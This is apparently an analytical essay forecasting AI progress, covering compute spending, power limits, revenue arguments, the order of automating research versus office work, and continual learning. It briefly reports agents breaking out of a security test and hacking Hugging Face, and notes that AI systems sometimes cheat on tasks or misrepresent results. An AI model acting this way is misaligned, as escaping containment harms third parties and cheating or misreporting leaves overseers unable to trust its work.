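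Plausible corrections don't change the answer much at the higher growth rates. The figure for world output is a few years out of date, and output will keep growing. Growth of 5 percent a year in money terms would add three to six months to the first two rows and more than a year to the last. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) attributes about three quarters of the spending to AI infrastructure, and counting only that part adds about half a year at 70 percent growth. The calculation also leaves out every other buyer, and including them would shorten the time. SpaceX alone plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, about three times as much as in 2026.

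So spending can keep growing at its present rate until about 2030 before it reaches 5% of world output. It could go higher, but by then investors would be waiting for trillions of dollars a year in sales. For spending to keep growing at this rate through the 2030s, AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster.

If spending stopped growing, compute would still grow, but more slowly. Sales of computing power have been rising about 2.5-fold a year while spending has risen 1.7- to 1.8-fold, which suggests that a dollar buys about 40 percent more computing each year. This estimate is rough because the spending figure includes buildings and the sales figure includes purchases by other buyers. With steady spending, the capacity added each year would double about every two years instead of every nine months.

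### Power and building sites

Physical shortages could slow the loop before the money runs out. Microsoft recently cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because, Fitzgerald reports, other companies delivered capacity late. Data centers need chips, memory, buildings and grid connections together, so a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic stresses that undeveloped land can't replace a site that already has permits and a large power supply. Anthropic's partners therefore worked with several developers at once.

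AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand from data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, about five times as much. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year over the same five years, it would increase almost a hundredfold. If power supply grew only as much as McKinsey projects, chips would have to do about 19 times as much computing per watt to support that growth.

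A gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Anthropic's deals roughly fit this figure, at almost $35 billion for a little over a gigawatt of chips and nearly $11 billion per gigawatt for the buildings. Adding 126 gigawatts at these prices would cost around $6 trillion, which the four largest companies could cover by 2029 at their present growth rate. Power looks like the tighter limit in this comparison, though McKinsey's figure is a projection of demand, not a limit on supply.

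### Erdil's argument from revenue

Ege Erdil used revenue to argue that full automation is further off than most people in AI think. In April 2025, he estimated how large the AI industry would be if AI could do every job that people can do remotely. Labour receives about 60 percent of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Since the United States produces about a quarter of world output, the worldwide total would be about $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer remote jobs.

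Erdil then asked how long Nvidia's revenue would take to reach $20 trillion. On its long-run exponential path, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 revenue had risen by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. He chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. This gave him a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30 percent chance of ten years or less.

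The slowdown has a large effect because it compounds. Revenue has to double almost eight times to grow from $100 billion, roughly what buyers spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, to $20 trillion. Eight doublings take eight years at a steady rate of one a year. If each doubling takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, they take about 38 years when the first takes a year and 19 years when it takes six months. Erdil says his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size of the slowdown.

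Past industries give Erdil reason to expect a slowdown. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million. Their growth rates fell by a third to a half each time revenue doubled, a slightly sharper slowdown than Erdil assumed.

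Since Erdil wrote, AI revenue has grown faster than his middle path. He put the industry's revenue in early 2025 in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. Eighteen months later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualized revenue of $108 billion, so even if the industry started at $30 billion, revenue doubled about every ten months. Their combined sales rose by almost half in the latest quarter. Capital spending, which is closer to the chip sales Erdil measured, grew by 84 percent over the past year, a little short of doubling.

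This is still weak evidence against his two-decade forecast. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, a much steeper drop than he assumed, while OpenAI's growth picked up. At this stage, a few quarters of data can fit either continued exponential growth or the start of a slowdown.

The $20 trillion threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that AI companies would collect about as much as the workers now earn. Competition might push prices far lower. If AI did all remote work at a tenth of today's wages, the industry's revenue would be only $2 trillion, a level it would reach about three doublings before $20 trillion. Customers might then buy much more of the work because it was cheap, which would raise revenue again. Revenue is therefore a better guide to how much investment AI can attract than to how many jobs it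 can do.

Erdil also calculated that in early 2025 the industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, although models had become far more capable. OpenAI's results fit this. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about a third of this year's, and by You's estimate it had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year, or about $8,000 a year for each.

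A large data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. If every dollar of revenue went into new chips, with nothing left for electricity or wages, annual revenue of $10,000 per H100 equivalent would let the stock of chips grow by 20 percent a year. The stock more than tripled each year, so investors and older businesses must have paid for nearly all of the growth.

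Anthropic may have broken this pattern. It had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Even if it had started with as much as OpenAI and tripled it by September, its third-quarter sales would be about $13,000 a year per H100 equivalent, and the true figure is probably higher. If revenue per chip keeps rising, AI companies will be able to fund much more of their expansion from revenue.

### Does the loop need broad automation?

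Erdil expects economic feedback to accelerate AI only after AI has automated much of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same loop can operate inside a single company. If better models bring in more sales, the company can buy more chips and data even when national output barely changes. They think this is obviously already happening.

In their model, the loop through training compute can accelerate AI without any help from better algorithms if

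(rise in revenue from 1 percent more capability) × (rise in capability from 1 percent more training compute) > 1,

with both rises in percent and investment growing in step with revenue. Nothing in this condition requires the revenue to come from many industries. But it suits one company better than a whole industry, because one company can buy more chips without driving up their price. When four companies spend $210 billion in a quarter, they compete for the same chips, electricians and grid connections. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main numerical estimates, partly because they expect large ones to be slower.

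Programming has already advanced the loop considerably. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes Anthropic's sales lead over OpenAI partly to its coding tool. Meta's plans show that the research loop can help as well. Meta says its AI app Muse needs a lot of compute to run, but it expects to make the app more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would allow a profit once sales grow.

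Software revenue alone can't support this growth for much longer. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and 2 percent of world output would be about $2.1 trillion a year. On their present trend, the four largest investors would be spending that much by 2028, so AI companies would need to capture the entire software market just to match it. Cheaper software might enlarge the market, and investors can wait some years for returns. But to support spending of $5 trillion a year, AI would also have to earn large sums from other work, such as accounting, customer service, law and administration. That market is much wider than programming but still far smaller than the whole economy, since Erdil estimates remote work alone at $20 trillion.

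## Which will be automated first, AI research or ordinary work?

The economic loop needs AI that can earn money from ordinary work, and the research loop needs AI that can do the work of an AI laboratory. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to master ordinary work first.

An Epoch AI article argues that by the time AI can do everything research requires, it will be able to do most other jobs too and will already have taken over a large share of the routine ones. According to the article, people expect science to be automated early because it looks like pure reasoning, which recent models are good at, but research also requires long projects, coordination and often physical work.

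### A test on job descriptions

Erdil and Barnett checked this against O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. They judged that six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic and mathematics, including code. These include teaching, writing journal articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug dosages. The six tasks make up 43 percent of the list, or 40 percent when weighted by O\*NET's importance scores.

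They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need skilled computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present. They concluded that much research involves physical work or acting independently over long periods.

However, Erdil and Barnett report no results for ordinary jobs, so the test can't show which kind of work AI will automate first. Electricians and shop assistants might well score lower than medical scientists.

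The test also combines two different obstacles. Three of the eight tasks that the medical scientist can't do by reasoning alone clearly require physical work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory instruments. Another of the eight, planning and directing a study, is hard mostly because it takes persistence and coordination, and AI has become much better at long tasks since Erdil and Barnett wrote in early 2025. AI research needs no wet laboratory, so the physical obstacle barely applies to it.

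O\*NET is too coarse to show how far the other obstacle applies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the first task listed for the closest occupation is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. The article proposes a separate list of more than 60 tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It also notes that current benchmarks miss work such as coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear standard of success. That supports a narrower version of Erdil and Barnett's argument, that AI research is hard to automate because it takes judgement and long-term management.

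### Reasons to expect AI research first

Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other work. They note that AI research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, that automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. Others who expect this add that AI researchers are expensive and that few rules require a human to do their jobs, though some of these six reasons are much stronger than others.

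AI research is digital, unlike nursing or plumbing, but so is bookkeeping. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages, according to the estimate by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman that Erdil used in his revenue forecast. Even if AI research were the last of these jobs to be automated, it would still come before the jobs that earn the other 54 percent, provided that robots took longer to learn those. AI research is therefore much more likely to be automated before most other work than before most office work.

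Clear measures of success matter more, because they let companies train models by trial and error, as they already do in mathematics and coding. In parts of AI research, for example, an agent can rewrite training code, measure how fast it runs and try again. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

Research also tolerates more failure than work such as payroll, which has to be right nearly every time. A laboratory still gains if nine ideas out of ten are useless, as long as a test picks out the tenth. But the failed ideas use up experimental compute, and quick tests work better for small questions than large ones. Researchers may need six months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their results, so a good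 score doesn't always mean good research.

Salaries could determine the order if the first AI able to do a whole job is expensive to run. At $100 an hour, it would be worth using in place of a researcher who costs $500 an hour, but not a clerk who costs $30. OpenAI's use of its own models fits this pattern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median user in its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates amount to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, which few firms would spend on AI for a clerk. The financial advantage of automating research first will shrink as AI gets cheaper, though, and the total payroll for ordinary work is far larger. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect laboratories to earn more from AI that can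 operate commercial software and do standard office tasks than from AI that reasons like a Nobel laureate.

Light regulation is a weaker reason, since most office work is lightly regulated too. The laboratories have also had to restrict their own automation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter controls and paused some training of its latest models. In August it further restricted Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the compute used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 percent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop, so the restrictions mainly changed which models researchers worked on rather than how much compute they used.

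The laboratories have an advantage in automating their own research because they know how the work is done. They can record how their engineers fix a failed training run, and they can start using a new tool the day it is ready. To automate an insurer's claims department, they first need to find out how it works, then persuade the insurer to change it.

Evidence from ordinary jobs complicates both predictions. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI from workers, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks in their own occupations. They tested whether AI improves in "crashing waves", with sudden gains on a few tasks, or in "rising tides", with gradual gains across many, and found little evidence of crashing waves. This makes it somewhat less likely that AI will master the work of a laboratory and little else. But the findings are preliminary, and because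 the tasks were broad, the study could have missed sudden progress on narrower tasks within them.

Routine work isn't always easier for AI either. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member tried AI systems on tasks from their own job. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but its style and accuracy were so poor that the staff member would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied part of an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack, but had trouble with the footnotes. The staff member gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do the copying task by mid-2028 and the writing by late 2028 or early 2029. These are one person's guesses, based on systems that are no longer the best available. Still, the gap between the forecasts for a clerical chore and for skilled writing is only about half a year, much smaller than Erdil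 and Barnett's argument would suggest.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers predicted that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected coding to be automated first, initially through better assistants and later through agents that work alone. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports these predictions.

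The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates the company's research work on the six-point scale that Epoch AI developed for its task list. In August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent of the work and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The other shares in the table are calculated by subtraction.

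| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, occasional help, or faster work on parts of a task | Less than 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | Between 64% and 74% |
| 4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
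| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |

The jump since February looks so large partly because Anthropic counts the work that crosses a threshold. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all past it. The rise from less than 1 percent to 26 percent therefore doesn't mean Claude did at least 26 times as much research.

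The ratings are also hard to check. Anthropic had its own models rate the work using internal records, which included Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Epoch AI calls its scale quite subjective even when people apply it. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which mainly assessed whether AI was making research faster overall. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't examine it.

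On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under people's direction and can complete "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The "well-defined" condition matters because much of what senior researchers do is turn vague problems into well-defined ones. OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

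Its usage data suggest the same division of labour. From January to August, its researchers used agents more for every kind of research activity, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents still needed help with longer tasks. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

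Independent tests have found a similar weakness. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, but they do test open-ended research, which the companies' figures on code and working hours leave out.

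AI has made some progress on judgement too. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed, though only in some situations. Choosing between a few given ideas is also easier than deciding what a laboratory should do next year. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where the bar is usually lower than at the main conference. AI can't yet do all of the engineering either, as they report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

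### How much ordinary work does AI do now?

For the wider economy, most measurements are about firms. The share of American firms reporting AI use rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same US Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, a more demanding kind of use, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent, which suggests many firms are using more AI without handing over enough work to affect their results.

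The use of Claude outside Anthropic is also uneven. In an Economic Index report, Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations with Claude, but the ten most common made up 24 percent of the sample. Most of the heavily used tasks involved coding. In just over half of the conversations in the Claude app, people were learning, getting feedback or working on something with Claude. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software more often have it do whole tasks.

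Anthropic's 26 percent and the Census Bureau's 22 percent measure different things, so they don't show that AI research and ordinary work are almost equally automated.

| Measure | What the percentage refers to | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Research work at one company in which AI takes the lead | 26% |
| OpenAI's usage data | Time worked by AI agents, as a share of all agent and human time in its research organisation | About 76% |
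| Census Bureau survey | US firms that use AI | 22% |
| McKinsey's survey | Large firms that are scaling up AI agents | 40% |

The OpenAI figure follows from its report that agents work 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The choice of unit matters a lot, since OpenAI's research is probably not three times as automated as Anthropic's. Counting workdays can overstate automation because an agent can spend hours on something a person would finish in minutes, or run all night and produce nothing useful.

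In the Census survey, a firm where one accountant asks a chatbot for advice counts the same as a firm that has handed its whole call centre to AI. By that measure, AI research is already at 100 percent, because every leading laboratory uses AI. To put ordinary work on Anthropic's scale, researchers would need to rate the tasks inside each firm. As a hypothetical example, if AI led 5 percent of the work at each of the 22 percent of firms that use it, and all firms were the same size, it would lead only about 1 percent of the work in the economy. The true share within those firms would have to be far higher than 5 percent for ordinary work to match Anthropic's research.

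Part of this gap comes from the choice of company. Anthropic's researchers get new models first, know how to use them and can ask colleagues to fix the models' faults. It would be fairer to compare them with the most automated accounting firm or call centre, and the gap might then be much smaller. The firms' figures also measure how much they use AI, while Erdil and Barnett's argument is about what AI can do. A bank, for example, may take years to adopt AI that could already do much of its work.

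Even with these corrections, AI has probably automated more of the engineering side of AI research than of most office work. For AI research, this is evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view that ordinary work will be automated first. It is weak evidence about research that needs a physical laboratory, such as the medical science in their main example.

### Most of the research, or all of it?

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side defines "first". Erdil and Barnett compare the full automation of research with the automation of "a large share" of ordinary work, while Chan and colleagues compare AI research with "most other work". Suppose AI automates 40 percent of ordinary work, then all of AI research, then the other 60 percent of ordinary work. Ordinary work would come first by Erdil and Barnett's standard, because a large share of it was automated before research was, but AI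 research would come first by Chan and colleagues' standard, because most other work was automated later.

The two loops also need different amounts of automation. If AI can do half of an accountant's tasks, the accounting firm will pay for it, and the money can buy chips. In research, as in Tadepalli's model, the tasks that people still do can hold back everything else. In the simplest case, AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people take as long as before over the rest, so

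greatest possible speed-up = 1/(1 − f).

With f at 26 percent, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, the limit is 10 times, and at 99 percent, 100 times. The formula understates the possible speedup because researchers could skip some of the remaining tasks or do fewer of them, and because it leaves out the help that AI gives on tasks where people remain in charge. It also overstates the speedup because it ignores the time people spend supervising the work that AI leads. Still, it shows why automating the last tenth of the work could speed up the research loop more than automating the first nine tenths.

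Forecasters therefore need separate names for partial and complete automation. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* calls a system that makes AI research labour three times as fast a "3x AI". It uses "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" for systems that beat the best human experts at virtually every task people can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than about five times as much. By definition, AI at that level could do both AI research and nearly all office work. A 3x AI might be much narrower, and good mainly at coding and running experiments.

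OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, so people could still have work to do even if OpenAI meets it on time. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. They take full automation within a few years seriously, but say there are no good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

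AI also might not need to do everything that human researchers do. Epoch AI's article on AI research tasks gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the lessons of an experiment, which AI systems could skip if they share information in other ways. They might even make progress by methods quite unlike today's research, and then the percentage of human tasks they can do would be a poor guide.

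Erdil and Barnett's argument is most plausible for the remaining work of choosing directions, keeping a long project on course and coordinating many people or agents. If this work requires general abilities, perhaps including learning on the job, the system that finishes automating AI research could also run an accounts department or manage a supply chain. Laboratories would probably still use it for research first. They could start using it within days, while other firms would have to connect it to their records, change their procedures and decide who was responsible for its mistakes.

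## Must AI learn on the job before it can automate most work?

People get better at a job by doing it. A new bookkeeper learns within a few months which suppliers send wrong invoices and which manager expects a phone call before a large payment. A language model doesn't improve this way on its own. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and these normally stay fixed once a company releases the model. Continual learning is the ability of a deployed AI system to gain lasting skills and knowledge from its own experience. If most jobs require continual learning, AI must have it before it can earn the trillions of dollars a year that the economic loop eventually needs.

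*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, expresses the idea in an equation:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

θ is the weights, s is anything the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that updates the system. A system can learn by changing its weights, its stored records or both. Current agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex rely on stored records.

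### Six months in an accounts department

Suppose an AI assistant starts handling supplier invoices at a building firm. In its first week it pays a timber merchant on time, and the manager objects because the firm has an unwritten rule to hold timber invoices until a foreman has counted the delivery. Over six months the assistant comes across hundreds of similar practices, and a person in the job would also develop a feel for which invoices look wrong.

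The simplest way to keep a correction is to leave it in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. But at Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per working day, a window of a million tokens fills up in two days, and six months of work comes to about 60 million tokens.

The assistant could also write itself a note about timber invoices and read it before each payment. Notes are quick to write, and the manager can check them. But they hold only what someone thought to write down, and it is hard to explain why an invoice looks suspicious.

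Periodic retraining changes the weights only every few weeks or months. The developer's next general model may contain more information about invoices, but it will contain none about this firm unless the firm has shared its records.

| Method | What the assistant keeps after six months | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The last few days in full detail | Anything older, unless software copies it forward |
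| Stored notes | Facts and rules that someone wrote down | Reasons left out of the notes, and skills that are hard to describe |
| Periodic retraining | Patterns in the records used for training | Changes since the last round, and everything about the firm if it shares no records |
| Continual updates to the weights | Potentially both the rules and the skills | Possibly older skills, if the updates overwrite them |

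### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made this problem central to his forecasts in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more getting models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. A model often improved as he corrected it but lost those gains when the session ended, so he kept paying a person to do the work. He compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone to a line of beginners who each get one try and leave instructions for the next, where no instructions are good enough for a beginner to play well on the first try.

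Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have replaced less than 25 percent of white-collar jobs, even with more data on the tasks involved. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stopped then, companies could collect enough data to automate these jobs within five years.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this answer overlooks why people are useful. Laboratories prepare their slides differently, and every job includes many such small tasks, so building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved.

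He also treats AI companies' spending on training environments, the product that Mechanize sold, as evidence that models will not soon learn on the job. If models could soon learn Excel at work, he argues, nobody would need to build a practice version of it. This evidence is weaker, because he accepts that teaching common tools once is more efficient than having every copy learn them separately. Laboratories may also buy environments to earn more money in the meantime.

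AI revenue has since grown quickly without human-like learning on the job. But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales are about half a percent of Erdil's $20 trillion figure for all remote work. These sales fit Patel's view, because he expected AI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. They also show that the economic loop can start without continual learning.

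### Why updating the weights is hard

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training the building firm's assistant on invoices can damage its ability to write contracts or speak German. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. They can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training or by limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, but the model may then learn the new task less well.

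These methods can work for narrow systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested them on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, which introduced 25 product configurations over that time. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and training a separate model for each configuration. But a maintenance model makes only one kind of prediction, so the result may not carry over to an office assistant, which has thousands of skills to preserve.

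Sparse, delayed feedback is another problem. A maintenance model eventually gets clear feedback, because the machine either fails or keeps running. But the accounts manager might comment on only one payment in fifty, and a supplier might complain months after the mistake. The assistant then has to work out which of many decisions caused the complaint, and what to do differently in cases that look only partly similar.

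The firm may also refuse to let the AI company train a shared model on its invoices, since competitors use the same model and might learn its prices. Giving each customer its own weights would avoid this but could be expensive. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel calculates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only if it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. One person using a private copy might need over 100 times as much compute as a shared model would for the same work. A small building firm couldn't keep its own copy busy the way a large bank could.

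This cost would mostly disappear if the firm's knowledge could fit into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. Nobody yet knows whether an adapter can hold everything an experienced employee learns.

### New ways to limit forgetting

Several teams have tried to reduce forgetting by having a model teach itself. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to copy an expert's answers, which may be very unlike its own. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the expert's example differently:

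1. One copy of the model sees the task together with the expert's example, and acts as the teacher.
2. Another copy attempts the same task without the example.
3. Training adjusts the second copy so that its choices of words move closer to the teacher's.

The second copy practises on its own attempts, so it can learn the new skill while staying closer to how it already works. Shenfeld and colleagues report that this gives higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. When they taught one model several skills in sequence, it didn't get worse at the earlier ones.

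*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar method to learning by trial and error. The researchers trained a model on programming problems, then tested it on three benchmarks not used in training, which covered following instructions, open-ended requests and general knowledge. The method balanced learning and forgetting better than a standard reinforcement learning method did.

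However, *iSDFT* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model trained on its own attempts still forgot more of its old skills as training continued. The technique therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps those skills. It also needs expert examples or scores, and the accounts department would supply few of either.

### Could long context and notes be enough?

If a model can use its notes well, a firm may not need to change the model's weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post, predicts that relying on notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models are getting better at using notes and finding information in long contexts. In a test described in the post, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, but Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing it up.

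*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI systems gain from earlier experience in six fields, including software engineering and sales forecasting. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

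They ran each system with and without access to its earlier experience, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25 percent. The table gives some of the results.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Average gain | Average cost of a run |
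|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad that the model updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

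Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did just as well, with margins of error of 6 to 9 percentage points. The test also favors the full history because it has only tens of problems, whereas the history of six months at a firm would no longer fit in the context window. They didn't test systems that update their weights, and more capable models have come out since.

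An AI model's notes can get worse with longer use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, describes a study in which a model repeatedly condensed its experience into text. The notes helped at first, but after enough rewriting the model did worse than with no memory.

Better models don't reliably solve this either. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 tasks to compare ways for agents to write reusable instructions from their experience. Agents did better with instructions from any of the methods than with none, but more powerful models didn't consistently write better instructions. The methods helped most with clear, repeatable procedures and did poorly on open-ended work. The assistant could therefore learn the timber rule from notes fairly easily, but notes might not help it judge an unusual invoice.

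*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five connected assignments. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a fault, adapts the fix, checks security and writes a notice to customers, reusing its earlier findings. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7 percent of assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback, and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

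That score measures learning less well than it seems to. An assignment passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the average checklist has 27 items. A system that gets each item right 98 percent of the time would pass only about 58 percent of assignments if its errors were independent. A failure also ends the task, so all later assignments count as failures too. To measure learning, the researchers would have to compare each agent with an identical one whose memory they erased before every task, which they haven't yet done.

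### Could companies just retrain more often?

Retraining might be a practical substitute for learning on the job if it were cheap and frequent. A startup called Trajectory already sells automatic retraining. According to Inc. Russia, customers connect an openly available model to their work software and collect feedback on the model's performance, which Trajectory's system then uses to retrain it. Two customers, Harvey and Rogo, use the system to teach models about contract analysis and company valuation. Investors recently valued the 18-person company at $300 million.

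A service like this partly addresses Patel's macrophage example, because people no longer have to build a training programme for every task by hand. If the building firm retrained its assistant every month, a new practice would be added to the weights after two weeks on average, and the assistant could use a written note until then. Few office rules change fast enough for that delay to matter.

How much the model learns from each correction matters more. A good bookkeeper needs to hear about the timber invoices only once, and will probably ask whether the same rule applies to bricks. If a model needs hundreds of examples to learn the rule, retraining it every night won't help, because the firm doesn't have that many. Trajectory's funding shows that investors expect demand for retraining, but not that its customers' models learn as efficiently as a good bookkeeper.

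### Could automated researchers solve the problem?

People who expect a software intelligence explosion can accept that continual learning is important and still think automated AI researchers would soon invent it. Forgetting is a technical problem that teams can study on small models with automatic scoring. Most recent methods came from ordinary machine learning research, the kind of work AI might automate first.

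Patel finds this implausible. He says people have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he doubts that AI could find it without the basic learning ability of a child. But researchers can build a machine that has an ability they lack. Engineers who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads have built calculators that can multiply them. Patel's objection is stronger if research depends on learning from experience, for example to develop a sense of which experiments are worth running.

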